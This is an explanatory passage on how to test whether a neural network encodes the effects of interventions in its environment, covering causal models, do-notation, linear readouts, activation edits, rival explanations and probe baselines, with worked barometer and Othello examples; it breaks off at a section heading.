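# How to show that a neural network encodes what interventions do in its environment

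## What it means to encode the effects of interventions

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a body of data. It doesn't produce a description of what the network has learned, so researchers have to find out by experiment. Among other things, they look for a model of the environment behind the data, such as the board behind a list of chess moves or the atmosphere behind a series of weather maps. Such a model may encode only the environment's current state, or it may also encode the environment's interventional structure, meaning how its variables respond when something from outside sets one of them. Planning with a network requires this interventional structure, because planning means comparing what would follow from different actions.

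### Activations, readouts and edits

When a network processes an input, each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's numbers. These intermediate numbers are called activations. They last for one run, whereas the weights stay the same from run to run.

A readout, which many papers call a probe, is a simple, usually linear function that an experimenter fits to recover some environment variable, such as air pressure, from the network's activations. If the readout gives the right value on inputs it wasn't fitted on, the variable counts as represented. The function has to be simple because a complicated one could compute the variable itself, and its success would then be weak evidence that the network represents the variable.

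An edit is a change that the experimenter makes to the activations during a run, so that the rest of the run uses the altered values. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes an early case, published in 2017 by Alec Radford and colleagues. They had trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and found a single unit whose activation tracked the sentiment of the review. The network produced negative text when they held the unit at zero and positive text when they held it at one.

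### Causal models and do(X = x)

A structural causal model consists of a set of variables and, for each variable, an equation that determines its value from its direct causes and some random noise. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives the causal graph. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses the example of a gas grill, in which the gas level depends on the knob, the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and the meat depends on the flame. Intervening on the flame means replacing its equation with a fixed value and leaving every other equation unchanged. If the knob is on high and someone forces the flame to low, the meat comes out rare but the knob stays on high, because the effects of an intervention only follow the arrows forward.

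The usual notation for setting X to x by intervention is do(X = x), from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y when X happens to be x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when something from outside has set X to x, cutting X off from its usual causes. The two can differ if X and Y share a cause, because X is evidence about that cause only when its value arose naturally.

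The effects of an intervention can be calculated with the truncated factorisation, which Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, take as the defining property of a causal network. Without an intervention, the joint probability of all the variables is the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes. To get the joint probability under do(X = x), we remove the factor for X and set X to x in the remaining factors.

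### The barometer and the storm

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) uses a standard example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. A drop in air pressure lowers a barometer's reading and also causes a storm, so low readings come before storms without causing them.

In an invented example, pressure is low with probability 0.3. The barometer reads low with probability 0.9 if pressure is low and 0.1 if it is not. A storm follows with probability 0.8 if pressure is low and 0.1 if it is not. Pressure is the only connection between the reading and the storm.

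Suppose first that someone looks at the barometer and sees a low reading. Low readings occur in two ways, with low pressure and without it:

P(low reading) = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.27 + 0.07 = 0.34

Storms follow 0.8 of the first portion and 0.1 of the second, so

P(storm | low reading) = (0.27 × 0.8 + 0.07 × 0.1) / 0.34 = 0.223 / 0.34 = 0.66

Now suppose that someone takes hold of the needle and pushes it to low. The factor for the reading drops out, and pressure keeps its ordinary probability:

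P(storm | do(low reading)) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

This is also the chance of a storm on a day when nobody has looked at the barometer. The same arithmetic gives the other cases.

| Event | P(low pressure) | P(low reading) | P(storm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody looks or interferes | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Someone sees a low reading | 0.79 | 1 | 0.66 |
| Someone sees a high reading | 0.05 | 0 | 0.13 |
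| Someone forces the needle low | 0.30 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Someone forces the needle high | 0.30 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Something sets the pressure low | 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Something sets the pressure to normal | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A forecaster that has learned the two rows about seeing predicts as well as any forecaster with only a barometer can, but it can still be badly wrong about the two rows about forcing the needle. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a model can predict regional birth rates well from stork numbers and still fail to predict what would happen if someone doubled the number of storks.

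More data of the same sort does not help, because a different world could produce the same records. In a second world, the needle might cause storms, with probability 0.66 when it is low and 0.13 when it is high. The records of readings and storms would look exactly like those of the first world, but forcing the needle low would raise the chance of a storm to 0.66. Records that include actions can also mislead. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) points out that hidden factors may influence both an agent's choice of action and what happens afterwards. If the staff of a weather station push the needle down only when they see black clouds, their logbook will show storms following the push, even if the push has no effect on the weather.

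### Two claims that share the word "causal"

A very small network might forecast storms from a barometer reading. A hidden unit, p, computes the probability that pressure is low, which is 0.794 after a low reading and 0.045 after a high one. The network outputs 0.1 + 0.7p as the probability of a storm. This gives 0.66 after a low reading and 0.13 after a high one, and both figures are correct.

An experimenter now edits the activation that carries the reading, changing it from high to low, and the output rises from 0.13 to 0.66. This shows that an internal variable affects the network's output. The network does not, however, encode how the needle affects storms in the environment. Forcing the real needle from high to low leaves the chance of a storm at 0.31, while the edit suggests an effect of about 0.5. Inside the network, the reading affects the pressure variable, which in turn affects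 the storm output, because the network infers them in that order, whereas in the environment pressure affects both the reading and the storm.

The same network does better on pressure. Editing p to 1 gives an output of 0.8 and editing it to 0 gives 0.1, which matches the environment. But these edits don't change the activation that carries the reading, whereas a real fall in pressure would raise the probability of a low reading from 0.1 to 0.9. So the network gets one causal link right, lacks another and would mislead about a third. We can't say whether it encodes causal structure until we specify the variables and interventions.

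The two claims are easy to confuse because the literature uses the same terms for both. Li and colleagues use "causal world model" to mean a representation of the environment's state that affects the output, and they leave the effects of actions to future work. Richens and Everitt use the term to mean a causal model of the environment. The do-notation also has two uses. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) apply it to activations inside a language model, but say they are not suggesting that networks form causal models of their training data.

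In GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather forecasting network, the first claim holds without the second. GraphCast computes internally on a mesh of 40,962 points around the globe. In *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, Gu and Last (2026) edited features of its activations, which are patterns that a separate network had learned to pick out. One feature is active at the same mesh points whatever the weather, even when the experimenter rotates the whole atmosphere to other longitudes. Removing it raised the 48-hour forecast error for the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface by 19%, while removing a feature with similar coverage of the globe added almost nothing. The first feature therefore matters to the output, but it does not track any state of the atmosphere, so we cannot learn from the edit what some atmospheric variable does.

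Gu and Last's experiments on tropical cyclones are harder to judge. When they returned a feature associated with convection to its storm-free level, the forecast deepening of seven cyclones fell by a median of 2.5 hPa, compared with less than 0.1 hPa for control features that were active about as often. A meteorologist would expect a change in that direction, but the result only shows how GraphCast behaves. The feature is labeled "convection" because of a statistical association, and Gu and Last claim only that it influences the network's own computation. To support the second claim, someone would have to suppress convection in a physical simulation of the same storms and check that the pressure changes by a similar amount.

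### The target claim

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) gives the core requirement that a model tracks something causally only if it represents probabilities of the form P(p | do(X = x)); representing P(p | X = x) is not enough. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) supplies much of the further detail an experiment needs by tying every result to a declared set of variables, a time horizon, and a set of starting states and action sequences. The following version of the claim covers edits as well as actions.

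A network encodes what interventions do in its environment if its internal states and outputs respond to each intervention as the environment would, to within a stated tolerance. This definition applies to a stated set of variables, interventions and starting states, over a stated time horizon.

In symbols, take a starting state s and an intervention do(X = x). Let Q(Y | X → x, s) be what the readouts and outputs give for a variable Y after the network has undergone the corresponding change. The claim is that

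Q(Y | X → x, s) ≈ P(Y | do(X = x), s)

for every Y in the set. The experimenter can bring about the change on the left with an edit to the represented value of X, or by feeding the action in through the network's ordinary input.

The variables that an intervention should leave unchanged matter as much as those it should change. If every edit to a network moved every variable, the network would get the effect of pressure on storms roughly right, but it would wrongly predict that moving a barometer's needle affects storms.

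The ordinary input must also be able to indicate an intervention. The small forecaster receives only a reading, so it can't distinguish a needle that fell from one that somebody pushed. Suppose an engineer adds a second input that is 1 when a hand has moved the needle, and trains the network on many such cases. The network may now output 0.31 whenever that input is 1, but it could do so by a fixed rule while p still jumps to 0.794 at every low reading. The claim therefore includes internal states, because represented pressure should stay at 0.3 after a forced reading.

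A network can encode the current state of its environment accurately and still predict the effects of interventions poorly. Vakalis tested three versions of a network trained on video of a simulated running animal. A readout recovered the animal's current speed from the activations, but the network's predictions of how changing the motor commands would affect that speed were worse than predicting no change.

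### Having the information, being able to edit it, and using it

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation. It distinguishes between whether an internal state carries information, whether that information is in a usable format, and whether the system uses it. The same distinctions apply to information about interventions, and evidence for one of these properties is often weak evidence for the others.

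In the least demanding sense, a network encodes the effect of an intervention if the information is somewhere in it. The small forecaster in a sense already contains the correct figure for a forced needle, 0.31. An analyst can average p over ordinary readings, which gives 0.34 × 0.794 + 0.66 × 0.045 = 0.30, and put the result into the output formula to get 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.31. But the network never does this calculation, and the decisive causal knowledge came from the analyst, who had to know beforehand that pressure moves the needle and that the needle affects nothing.

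Richens and Everitt prove a much stronger result of this type. For agents whose decisions do not alter the environment, they show that an agent whose choices stay close to optimal under a wide enough range of interventions has a policy "informationally equivalent" to an approximate causal model. Someone who could observe its choices under all those interventions could reconstruct the model's graph and probabilities. Here the causal knowledge does come from the agent. The theorem doesn't establish how the agent stores that knowledge, or whether any group of activations represents pressure and nothing else.

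A representation is editable if the experimenter can set one variable in it without changing the others. Information can be present without being easy to use. Baker and colleagues give the example of the retina, whose signals carry the identity of the object in view, though a simple readout cannot extract it until the brain has processed them further. A network might likewise mix pressure and reading so thoroughly that every edit to one disturbs the other, so a failed edit does not show that the information is absent.

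A network can encode a quantity without using it to produce its output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) constructs a network that adds three numbers, i, j and k. One hidden unit computes i + j, a second computes i + j + k and a third computes k. The output depends only on the second unit. A readout recovers i + j perfectly from the first unit, but editing that unit never changes the output. An experimenter who relied only on the readout would wrongly conclude that the network adds in two steps. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) warns of the same mistake in studies of models that reason in their activations instead of in text.

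*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts three criteria for a representation from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding: the activations carry information about a feature, the network uses that information, and the activations can misrepresent the feature. Edits depend on the third criterion, because setting p to 1 on a day with a high reading deliberately makes the forecaster misrepresent the pressure. If the output then goes to 0.8 while the barometer still reads high, the network is using its represented pressure, and the experimenter can compare that output with the environment.

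## Choosing the world, the training data and the rival explanations

To compare a network's response to an intervention with the environment's, an experimenter has to know how the environment would have responded. Nobody can find this out by experiment for the real weather, so most studies train a network on a small artificial world computed by a program, the simulator. The experimenter can pause the simulator, change one variable and let it continue.

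### The world and its correct responses

In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) built such a world, Rayworld. Two discs move at constant velocity across a flat field. An observer casts 128 rays, and each ray returns the brightness of the first disc it hits, or zero if it hits nothing. The network receives only these rows of 128 numbers and learns to predict the next row. The simulator's state consists of each disc's position and velocity in two dimensions, eight numbers in all. The intervention moves one disc to a random free spot without changing either disc's velocity. The simulator then advances one step and renders a row, which is the correct response to the intervention.

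Researchers have also used the board game Othello, in which a player places a disc to enclose a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The intervention changes the colour of one disc, and the correct response is the set of legal moves on the altered board.

Richens and Everitt distinguish three kinds of intervention. A hard intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable to a fixed value. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as shifting an object two metres to the left. A soft intervention may make a variable depend on new causes, which can conflict with the causal graph. For example, if Y causes X, making Y depend on X creates a loop. Hard and local interventions are compatible with any graph, so an experimenter can use them to test for the graph without assuming it.

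For each intervention, the experimenter should also write down what must stay the same. *CG-World* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this in a dataset of simulated scenes. Several branches start from the same state and may change the camera, the action or a mechanism such as friction. For each branch, the dataset records the target of the intervention, the variables that must not change and the outcome. The camera branches are a useful control because the objects move exactly as before and only the picture differs.

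If the world contains randomness, two runs can differ by chance as well as because of the intervention. To control for chance, *Do-JEPA* (2026) saves the simulator's full state and runs it forward twice with the same noise, once with the action of interest and once with a reference action. It then takes the difference between the two runs as the effect of the action.

### What each level of data can determine

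Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Association is about what to expect after seeing a low barometer reading, and intervention is about what to expect after forcing the reading low. Counterfactuals are about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates all three with an invented drug that helps patients with a natural resistance to a disease and harms the others. Doctors mostly give it to patients with a symptom that only resistant people show.

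- **Association:** 74% of the patients who took the drug survive, against 32% of those who did not.
- **Intervention:** if everyone had to take the drug, 25% would survive. If nobody could take it, 40% would.
- **Counterfactual:** of the untreated patients who died, about 2% would have lived if they had taken it.

The causal hierarchy theorem limits how far answers at one level settle the answers at the next. Bareinboim and colleagues prove it for models with finitely many variables and values and no causal loops. For every such model, there is another that produces exactly the same observations but differs on the effect of some intervention. For almost every such model, even knowing the effect of every intervention leaves some counterfactuals open. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

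The two barometer worlds, one with a needle that causes storms, are an example of the first part. Bareinboim and colleagues give a less obvious example, in which half of the patients receive a treatment, half recover, and the records show no association between the two. In one model that fits these records, the treatment does nothing, so forcing it on everyone leaves recovery at 1/2. In another, a quarter of the patients normally never receive the treatment but would recover if they did, so forcing it on everyone raises recovery to 3/4.

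The theorem limits what data can determine, but a network trained only on observations might still arrive at the right causal model because its architecture happens to favour it. Another network could fit the same data equally well and be wrong about interventions, so low prediction error is no evidence either way. The theorem also does not rule out causal inference from observations combined with assumptions. For example, someone who already knows part of the causal graph can often work out the effect of an intervention from observational data.

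Pearl has argued that networks trained to predict passively received data can learn only associations. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, reply that passively received data need not be observational, since a language model's training text includes descriptions of experiments that people have carried out.

They tested this on an artificial language describing 59,049 structural causal models, each with four variables and linear equations. Some strings reported noisy samples, often taken under interventions, and others answered counterfactual questions. For 1,000 of the models, the training data included no counterfactual strings. The network still answered counterfactual questions about these models with a mean error of 0.016 in the predicted value, compared with 2.237 for always guessing the average.

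This doesn't contradict the theorem. The training data included interventions, and the equations came from a narrow family in which every weight is −1, 0 or 1. The counterfactual answers can be calculated from the weights, and the strings about the other 58,049 models contained many examples of that calculation. An experimenter should therefore classify training data by what they describe, not by how the network received them.

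### When seeing an action is as good as forcing it

Many artificial worlds supply the network with actions as well as observations, and how those actions were chosen decides what a later test can show. Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *WhatIf*, give the condition for a robot, but it applies to any agent. Let h be the recorded history, a the action, s′ the next state and u whatever the records leave out, such as an object's mass. Then

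P(s′ | h, a) = Σ P(s′ | h, u, a) × P(u | h, a)

P(s′ | h, do(a)) = Σ P(s′ | h, u, a) × P(u | h)

where both sums run over u. The two lines differ only in the last factor. If the agent chose its action from the recorded history alone, perhaps with some random choice added, the action carries no further information about u. The last factors are then equal, and so are the two probabilities. Hidden variables do no harm by themselves. They cause trouble only when they also influence the choice of action.

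Brodjian and colleagues generated their Othello games by picking each move at random from the legal ones, so no hidden factor influences both a move and the moves after it. A network that has learned only which moves tend to follow which histories will therefore correctly predict what happens after a forced legal move, and a test made up of new legal moves can't distinguish it from a network that encodes what interventions do. In records of human games, a player's skill influences both the present move and the later ones. Strong play usually follows a strong move in these records, but it doesn't usually follow if a beginner is forced to make the same move.

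The equality holds for one step at a time, so an experimenter who wants to find the effect of a sequence of actions should feed them in one by one, letting the model predict the outcome of each before it receives the next. If the model conditions on the whole sequence at once, the later actions can carry information about the outcomes of the earlier ones.

*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) distinguishes two ways the equality can fail: a hidden common cause and an action that never occurs in the data. A small example shows both. A hidden signal is on half the time. An operator can see it and may pull a lever, and afterwards a lamp is lit or dark. In one world the lever controls the lamp, and in the other the signal does and the lever has no effect. The table gives the probability that the lamp is lit when the lever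 is down.

| How the lever comes to be down | Lever works | Lever does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The operator always copies the signal | 1 | 1 |
| The operator copies it nine times in ten | 1 | 0.9 |
| The operator tosses a coin | 1 | 0.5 |
| Someone forces the lever down | 1 | 0.5 |

Both worlds produce identical records if the operator always copies the signal. If a coin toss decides instead, the correct answer can be read from the records in both worlds. The hypotheses can be told apart when the operator copies the signal only some of the time. In that case, if the lever does nothing, an observational model gives 0.9 for a forced pull, while the correct answer is 0.5.

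Records with 0.9 in them also fit a third world, in which the lever works but sets the lamp wrongly one time in ten. The test is fair only if something else in the network's training rules that world out. The experimenter could include some pulls marked as forced, or add the signal to the records. Adding the signal makes the operator's slips informative, because a pull with the signal off lights the lamp only if the lever works. But if the operator never slips, the lever is never pulled with the signal off, and recording the signal doesn't help.

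*AnyGoal* (2026) points out another problem with poor coverage of actions. If an agent nearly always does the same thing in a given situation, a predictor can ignore the action and still fit the data. Prediction error would not reveal this.

An experimenter has two ways to distinguish a network that has learned only statistical associations from one that encodes what interventions do. The first is to build a hidden common cause into the training data, along with enough other evidence to determine the true effect. In one world from *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026), two variables have a correlation of −0.86 although raising the first raises the second. The second way is to test an intervention that never occurs in training, such as changing the colour of an Othello disc by hand. Passing this test is strong evidence that the network encodes interventions, because it must have applied what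 it learned to a new kind of change. A failure is weaker evidence against this, since the training data may not have determined the answer.

### What training requires a network to represent

A network may also fail a test because its training never required the variable the experimenter is looking for. Computational mechanics, a branch of physics that studies structure in random processes, makes this precise. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) put two histories in the same class if they give the same probabilities for everything that follows. They prove that these classes are the smallest summary of the past that allows the best possible prediction. If the network also receives outside inputs, such as actions, two histories belong in the same class only if they give the same predictions under every possible sequence of future inputs.

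Shalizi and Crutchfield call these classes "causal states", but they say that causality enters their theory only in the weak sense that one kind of event regularly follows another. The name therefore has little to do with interventions, and "minimal predictive summary" is a safer one.

The storm forecaster from the barometer example shows what the summary can leave out. It makes only two predictions, one for each reading, so the minimal summary has two classes, and training doesn't require the network to represent pressure separately from the reading. With the added input that shows whether a hand has moved the needle, every push leads to the same third prediction, so the summary has three classes. Training then requires the network to distinguish a pushed needle from one that fell, but not to encode which way the hand pushed.

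The simulator's state can never be coarser than the minimal summary, but it is often finer. In a variant of Othello without colour changes, a disc's square determines its colour, so good prediction doesn't require recording colour separately.

Brodjian and colleagues made the summary finer by rendering each Rayworld frame from a new viewpoint, which the network received only after it had fixed its internal state. Two arrangements of discs that look alike from one side may look different from another, so the internal state had to hold enough information to predict the frame from any viewpoint. In a version with eight rays, they scored edits of disc positions from −1, where the predicted frame matches the unedited world, to +1, where it matches the edited one. The new training raised the score from 0.21 to 0.55 for one editing method and from −0.07 to 0.42 for another. The gain disappeared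 when the network could reread the whole history while rendering.

That last result matters for transformers, the architecture behind most language models, because a transformer can normally access all of its earlier inputs. It doesn't need to carry a complete state forward, since at each step it can compute from those inputs only what the next prediction requires.

Before training, the experimenter should take pairs of histories that differ in the variable of interest and check in the simulator that the two histories in each pair lead to different futures. After training, the network's error should be close to the lowest possible. Otherwise, a failed test may only mean that the network learned badly. In standard Othello, the best possible predictor has an average loss of 2.011 per move, and one that ignores the history has 4.094. Brodjian and colleagues' network reached 2.029.

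### Four rival explanations

There are four common explanations for how a network might predict well without encoding what interventions do. A good design ensures that each of them predicts a different result from the target claim.

**A history table** maps familiar input histories to outputs. It works for histories close to those in training and fails for others, even when they lead to a familiar state. Researchers can guard against this explanation by using a world with far more possible histories than training examples and holding some histories out. Butkus and Kriegeskorte held out 1,000 models, so the network could not have memorised the answers for them. As another control, Brodjian and colleagues compared their edits with ones that inserted the average activations of the ten most similar training states. In Rayworld, the edits using averages did worse.

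**An observational model** stores which values occur together, so it predicts low pressure even when someone has forced the gauge's needle down. Its predictions about interventions are still correct where P(Y | X = x) equals P(Y | do(X = x)), as with random Othello moves.

**Local rules** are many narrow rules, each right for part of the training range. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it accurately predicted paths even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to output the force on a planet. The forces it produced did not follow Newton's law, and the law that best described them changed with the sample of solar systems. This evidence is somewhat indirect, because it shows how the network extends what it knows to a new task, not how it computed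 the orbits. A network that relies on local rules should predict the effects of interventions well in familiar conditions and, outside them, make errors that vary with the conditions.

**A state tracker** encodes the current state of the environment but not how a change spreads through it. A transformer could recompute the Othello board from the list of moves at every step without encoding a rule for getting from one board to the next. A readout would recover the board, and an edit to one square might change the predicted legal moves, but its later consequences would be missing or wrong. The network that Vakalis tested on the running animal fits this description.

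The table shows where the explanations part. It assumes a well-trained network and a variable that the minimal summary requires.

| Explanation | New history, familiar kind of state | Forced action, hidden common cause in training | Conditions outside the training range | Later effects of a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History table | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong, unless the result is familiar |
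| Observational model | Right | Wrong | Right only if the associations still hold | Causes change along with effects |
| Local rules | Right | Depends on the rule | Errors vary from place to place | Right in some situations only |
| State tracker | Current state right | Often wrong | Current state may be right | Missing or wrong |
| Interventional structure | Right | Right | Right within the declared range | Effects change and causes stay |

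No single column separates all five explanations, and a network can combine them. It might use local rules for common positions and a lookup table for openings.

### Fixing the rules of the test in advance

Every design leaves the experimenter to choose which layer to edit, how strongly to edit it, how to score the result and what score counts as success. An experimenter who makes these choices after seeing the results can make almost any network pass or fail.

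Vakalis fixed the target quantities before looking at any candidate network. She fixed the readouts and thresholds using 48 groups of simulated runs before scoring the networks on 96 others. She first ran the whole procedure on artificial systems with known faults, where it passed all ten tests set beforehand. These included distinguishing a missing variable from a badly predicted one and stopping if data had leaked between the sets.

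Thresholds for a successful edit should cover both the intended change and the rest of the output. Brodjian and colleagues count an edit as successful if its score on the −1 to +1 scale reaches 0.4 and the error over the whole output falls by at least a quarter. The first condition means the changed part of the prediction is more than twice as close to the edited world as to the unedited one. The second excludes edits that produce the right change but ruin the rest of the output. They chose the best layer and strength for each editing method on the same edits they reported, which makes success more likely, but choosing them on separate edits led to the same conclusions.

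Branches from one starting state resemble each other closely, so if a random shuffle puts some in the training set and others in the test set, a history table may pass the test. Cai and colleagues therefore keep all branches from a starting state in the same set. Vakalis uses a similar grouping in the statistics and counts each group of related runs as one independent observation, because a hundred actions tried from one starting state provide much less information than a hundred starting states.

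Researchers will still make some choices after seeing results. *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (2026), a study of models of student learning, lists in one place every threshold and procedure settled at that stage. Where a procedure changed, the paper reports the results of both versions, so readers can check whether the conclusion depends on the change.

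## Finding the represented variables and checking the readout

Any test of how a network responds to interventions needs a readout that translates activations into environment variables. If the readout for speed doesn't work, the network's predicted effects on speed will look wrong even if the network computes them correctly. Vakalis therefore first tests the readout on activations computed from real observations, and interprets predicted effects only if the readout recovers both the variable and the real effects of the actions.

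### Fitting and scoring

The experimenter runs the trained network on simulated histories without changing its weights. At each layer, they record the activations z and the simulator's state s at the same moment. They then fit a linear readout Wz + b, choosing W and b to minimise the squared difference from s. For a variable with a few possible values, such as the colour of an Othello square, they fit a classifier instead.

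*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) sets aside whole episodes for scoring because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

Brodjian and colleagues score a readout against a guess that ignores the network:

skill = 1 − (error of the readout) / (error of the guess)

The guess is the average for a continuous variable and the most common value for a categorical one. A skill of 0 means the readout is no better than the guess, and 1 means it is perfect. For continuous variables with squared error, skill equals R², the share of the variance that the readout explains.

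A readout with high skill can still be too imprecise for a later test. Suppose speeds have a standard deviation of 3 m/s and the readout has a typical error of 0.5 m/s. Its skill is 1 − 0.25/9 = 0.97, but if an action changes the speed by 0.1 m/s, the change may be too small to distinguish from the error.

### A definition of a world model

Li and colleagues define more exactly what a successful readout shows. An observation function α turns a state of the world, w, into the network's input. The first part of the network, f₁, turns the input into activations, and the second part turns the activations into the output. The activations contain a world model if there are two simple functions, g and φ, such that

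g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

to a good approximation for all states w. Here φ simplifies the world and g is the readout. In their example of a robot vacuum cleaner, w is the living room, α is the camera and φ(w) is the robot's state on a floor plan. The network has a world model if a simple readout recovers that state from its activations. Without the limit to simple functions, every network would qualify, because one could pick any g and define φ as whatever came out.

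Li and colleagues add further conditions to exclude trivial cases. They call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function recovers it from the raw input. This condition can be hard to meet. Counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear map of some geographical and social facts, so a linear map of the world inside a language model may come mostly from the input rather than from training. Similarly, Floris Takens proved that 2n + 1 successive measurements of a single quantity are usually enough to determine the full state of a smooth system with n dimensions. A network that receives such a series may therefore appear to have discovered hidden variables that its input already contained.

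A world model is "emergent" if no equally simple function recovers it from the output. A sentiment classifier's representation of sentiment, for example, isn't emergent, because the output already gives the sentiment. A world model is "causal" if it determines some aspect of the output that varies, and "causally complete" if it determines the whole output. The sentiment unit that Radford and colleagues found is causal but not causally complete, because sentiment alone doesn't determine the next character.

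The storm forecaster from the barometer example shows that these conditions are independent. Its estimate of the pressure, p, is causally complete. But p is not learned, because it is a linear function of the reading, and it is not emergent, because anyone can recover it from the output as (output − 0.1)/0.7.

The definition deliberately omits the effects of actions, so a state tracker can meet every condition. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider show that a readout can stay accurate while predictions of those effects get worse. They controlled a simulated cart with a pole, using the true state as the representation and the true simulator for prediction, then added increasing noise to the predictions. Control got worse, but the readouts kept an R² of 1 because they used only the encoding of the current state.

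### Baselines

Each baseline repeats the fit with one thing changed. If a baseline scores about as well as the original readout, the original score has a less interesting explanation.

| Change | What a similar score would suggest |
|---|---|
| Fit the readout to raw inputs | The data already contain the variable in a simple form |
| Fit it to an untrained copy of the network | The architecture makes the variable readable without training |
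| Replace the labels with random ones | The readout can memorise its answers |
| Give the readout more capacity, with a better score than a simple one | The readout may compute the variable itself |

**Raw inputs.** In Rayworld, a linear readout of the discs' positions and velocities had a skill of 0.87 on the trained network and 0.31 on the history of frames. This rules out the explanation that the state was already linearly available in the input. In Othello without colour changes, by contrast, the move list alone is enough for a linear readout. The comparison can be uneven if the input and the activations differ greatly in size. Li and colleagues suggest replacing the first part of the network with a random function with the same output size.

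The usual control is an untrained copy of the network. In Rayworld, a readout with one hidden layer did almost as well on untrained networks as on trained ones, with a difference in skill of at most 0.03. The exception was a version in which discs vanish for up to 12 frames, so the network has to remember where they are.

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) explains why even a linear readout can succeed on a network with random weights. A wide random layer computes many different curved functions of its input, and a weighted sum of enough of them can approximate almost any smooth function. In a simulation with two hidden coordinates, a random network about 100 units wide was enough for an R² near 1.

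On drawings of people and animals, a linear readout of their positions had an average R² of 0.88 for DINOv3, a trained image network, and 0.33 for an untrained network. But tuning the readout's penalty on large weights raised the untrained network's score to 0.66. A fair comparison therefore requires tuning the readout separately for each baseline.

**Random labels.** *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how much a readout can memorise. Hewitt and Liang fitted readouts for parts of speech to the activations of ELMo, a language network. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. Because these tags follow no grammatical rule, the readout has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

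| Readout | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Selectivity can also reveal an effect of training that accuracy barely shows. A linear readout was 96.6% accurate on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% accurate on an untrained network, but its selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang conclude that readouts on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

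In a simulated world, the random labels should depend on any superficial feature the readout might exploit, such as the last move in Othello. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), that feature is a hidden state's position in a chain of reasoning. The readouts predict whether inserting a given hidden state into a run will succeed, and earlier states succeed more often. One control gives each position a fixed random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 readouts in the main analysis beat the second control, so they had learned more than position.

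Shuffling labels across the whole dataset is a weaker control, because nothing the readout memorises can then help it on new examples. It mainly shows how large the errors are when the inputs carry no information about the labels, and it may reveal leaks between the fitting and scoring data.

A readout's score on a control task's random tags depends partly on how clearly the activations preserve the identity of each word, so it doesn't measure the readout alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a readout that got 74% of the random tags right. It had the worst selectivity in the comparison, although another test ranked it the best.

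A linear function can't work out every colour change in an Othello game from the list of moves, so if a linear readout recovers the board from the activations, the network must have computed much of the board state. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) gives a more general reason to start with linear readouts. It proves that, under certain assumptions, language models with the same behaviour have hidden states that differ only by an invertible linear map and a shift. A linear readout can therefore recover a variable equally well from either model.

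A larger readout may still be necessary if the network encodes a variable nonlinearly. Hewitt and Liang's results suggest keeping the readout's hidden layer small. Dropout, a common way to limit overfitting, did not reliably make their larger readouts more selective.

None of these baselines can rule out an observational model or a state tracker, because both may represent the current state well. Testing on held-out histories gives some evidence against a history table, as long as the readout is too simple to reconstruct the state from the history on its own.

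*Beyond Decodability* (2026) recommends also reversing the fit, alongside ordinary readouts, to predict the activations from the variables. This measures how much of the activations' variation the variables account for. Kutluozen and colleagues found a reverse R² of 0.18 for DINOv3 and 0.02 for its untrained copy. They expect that when this score is low, edits along a readout's direction will be less reliable in new conditions, but they have not tested this. A low score doesn't show that a variable is absent, since it may be only a small part of what the network represents.

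### Latent causal probing

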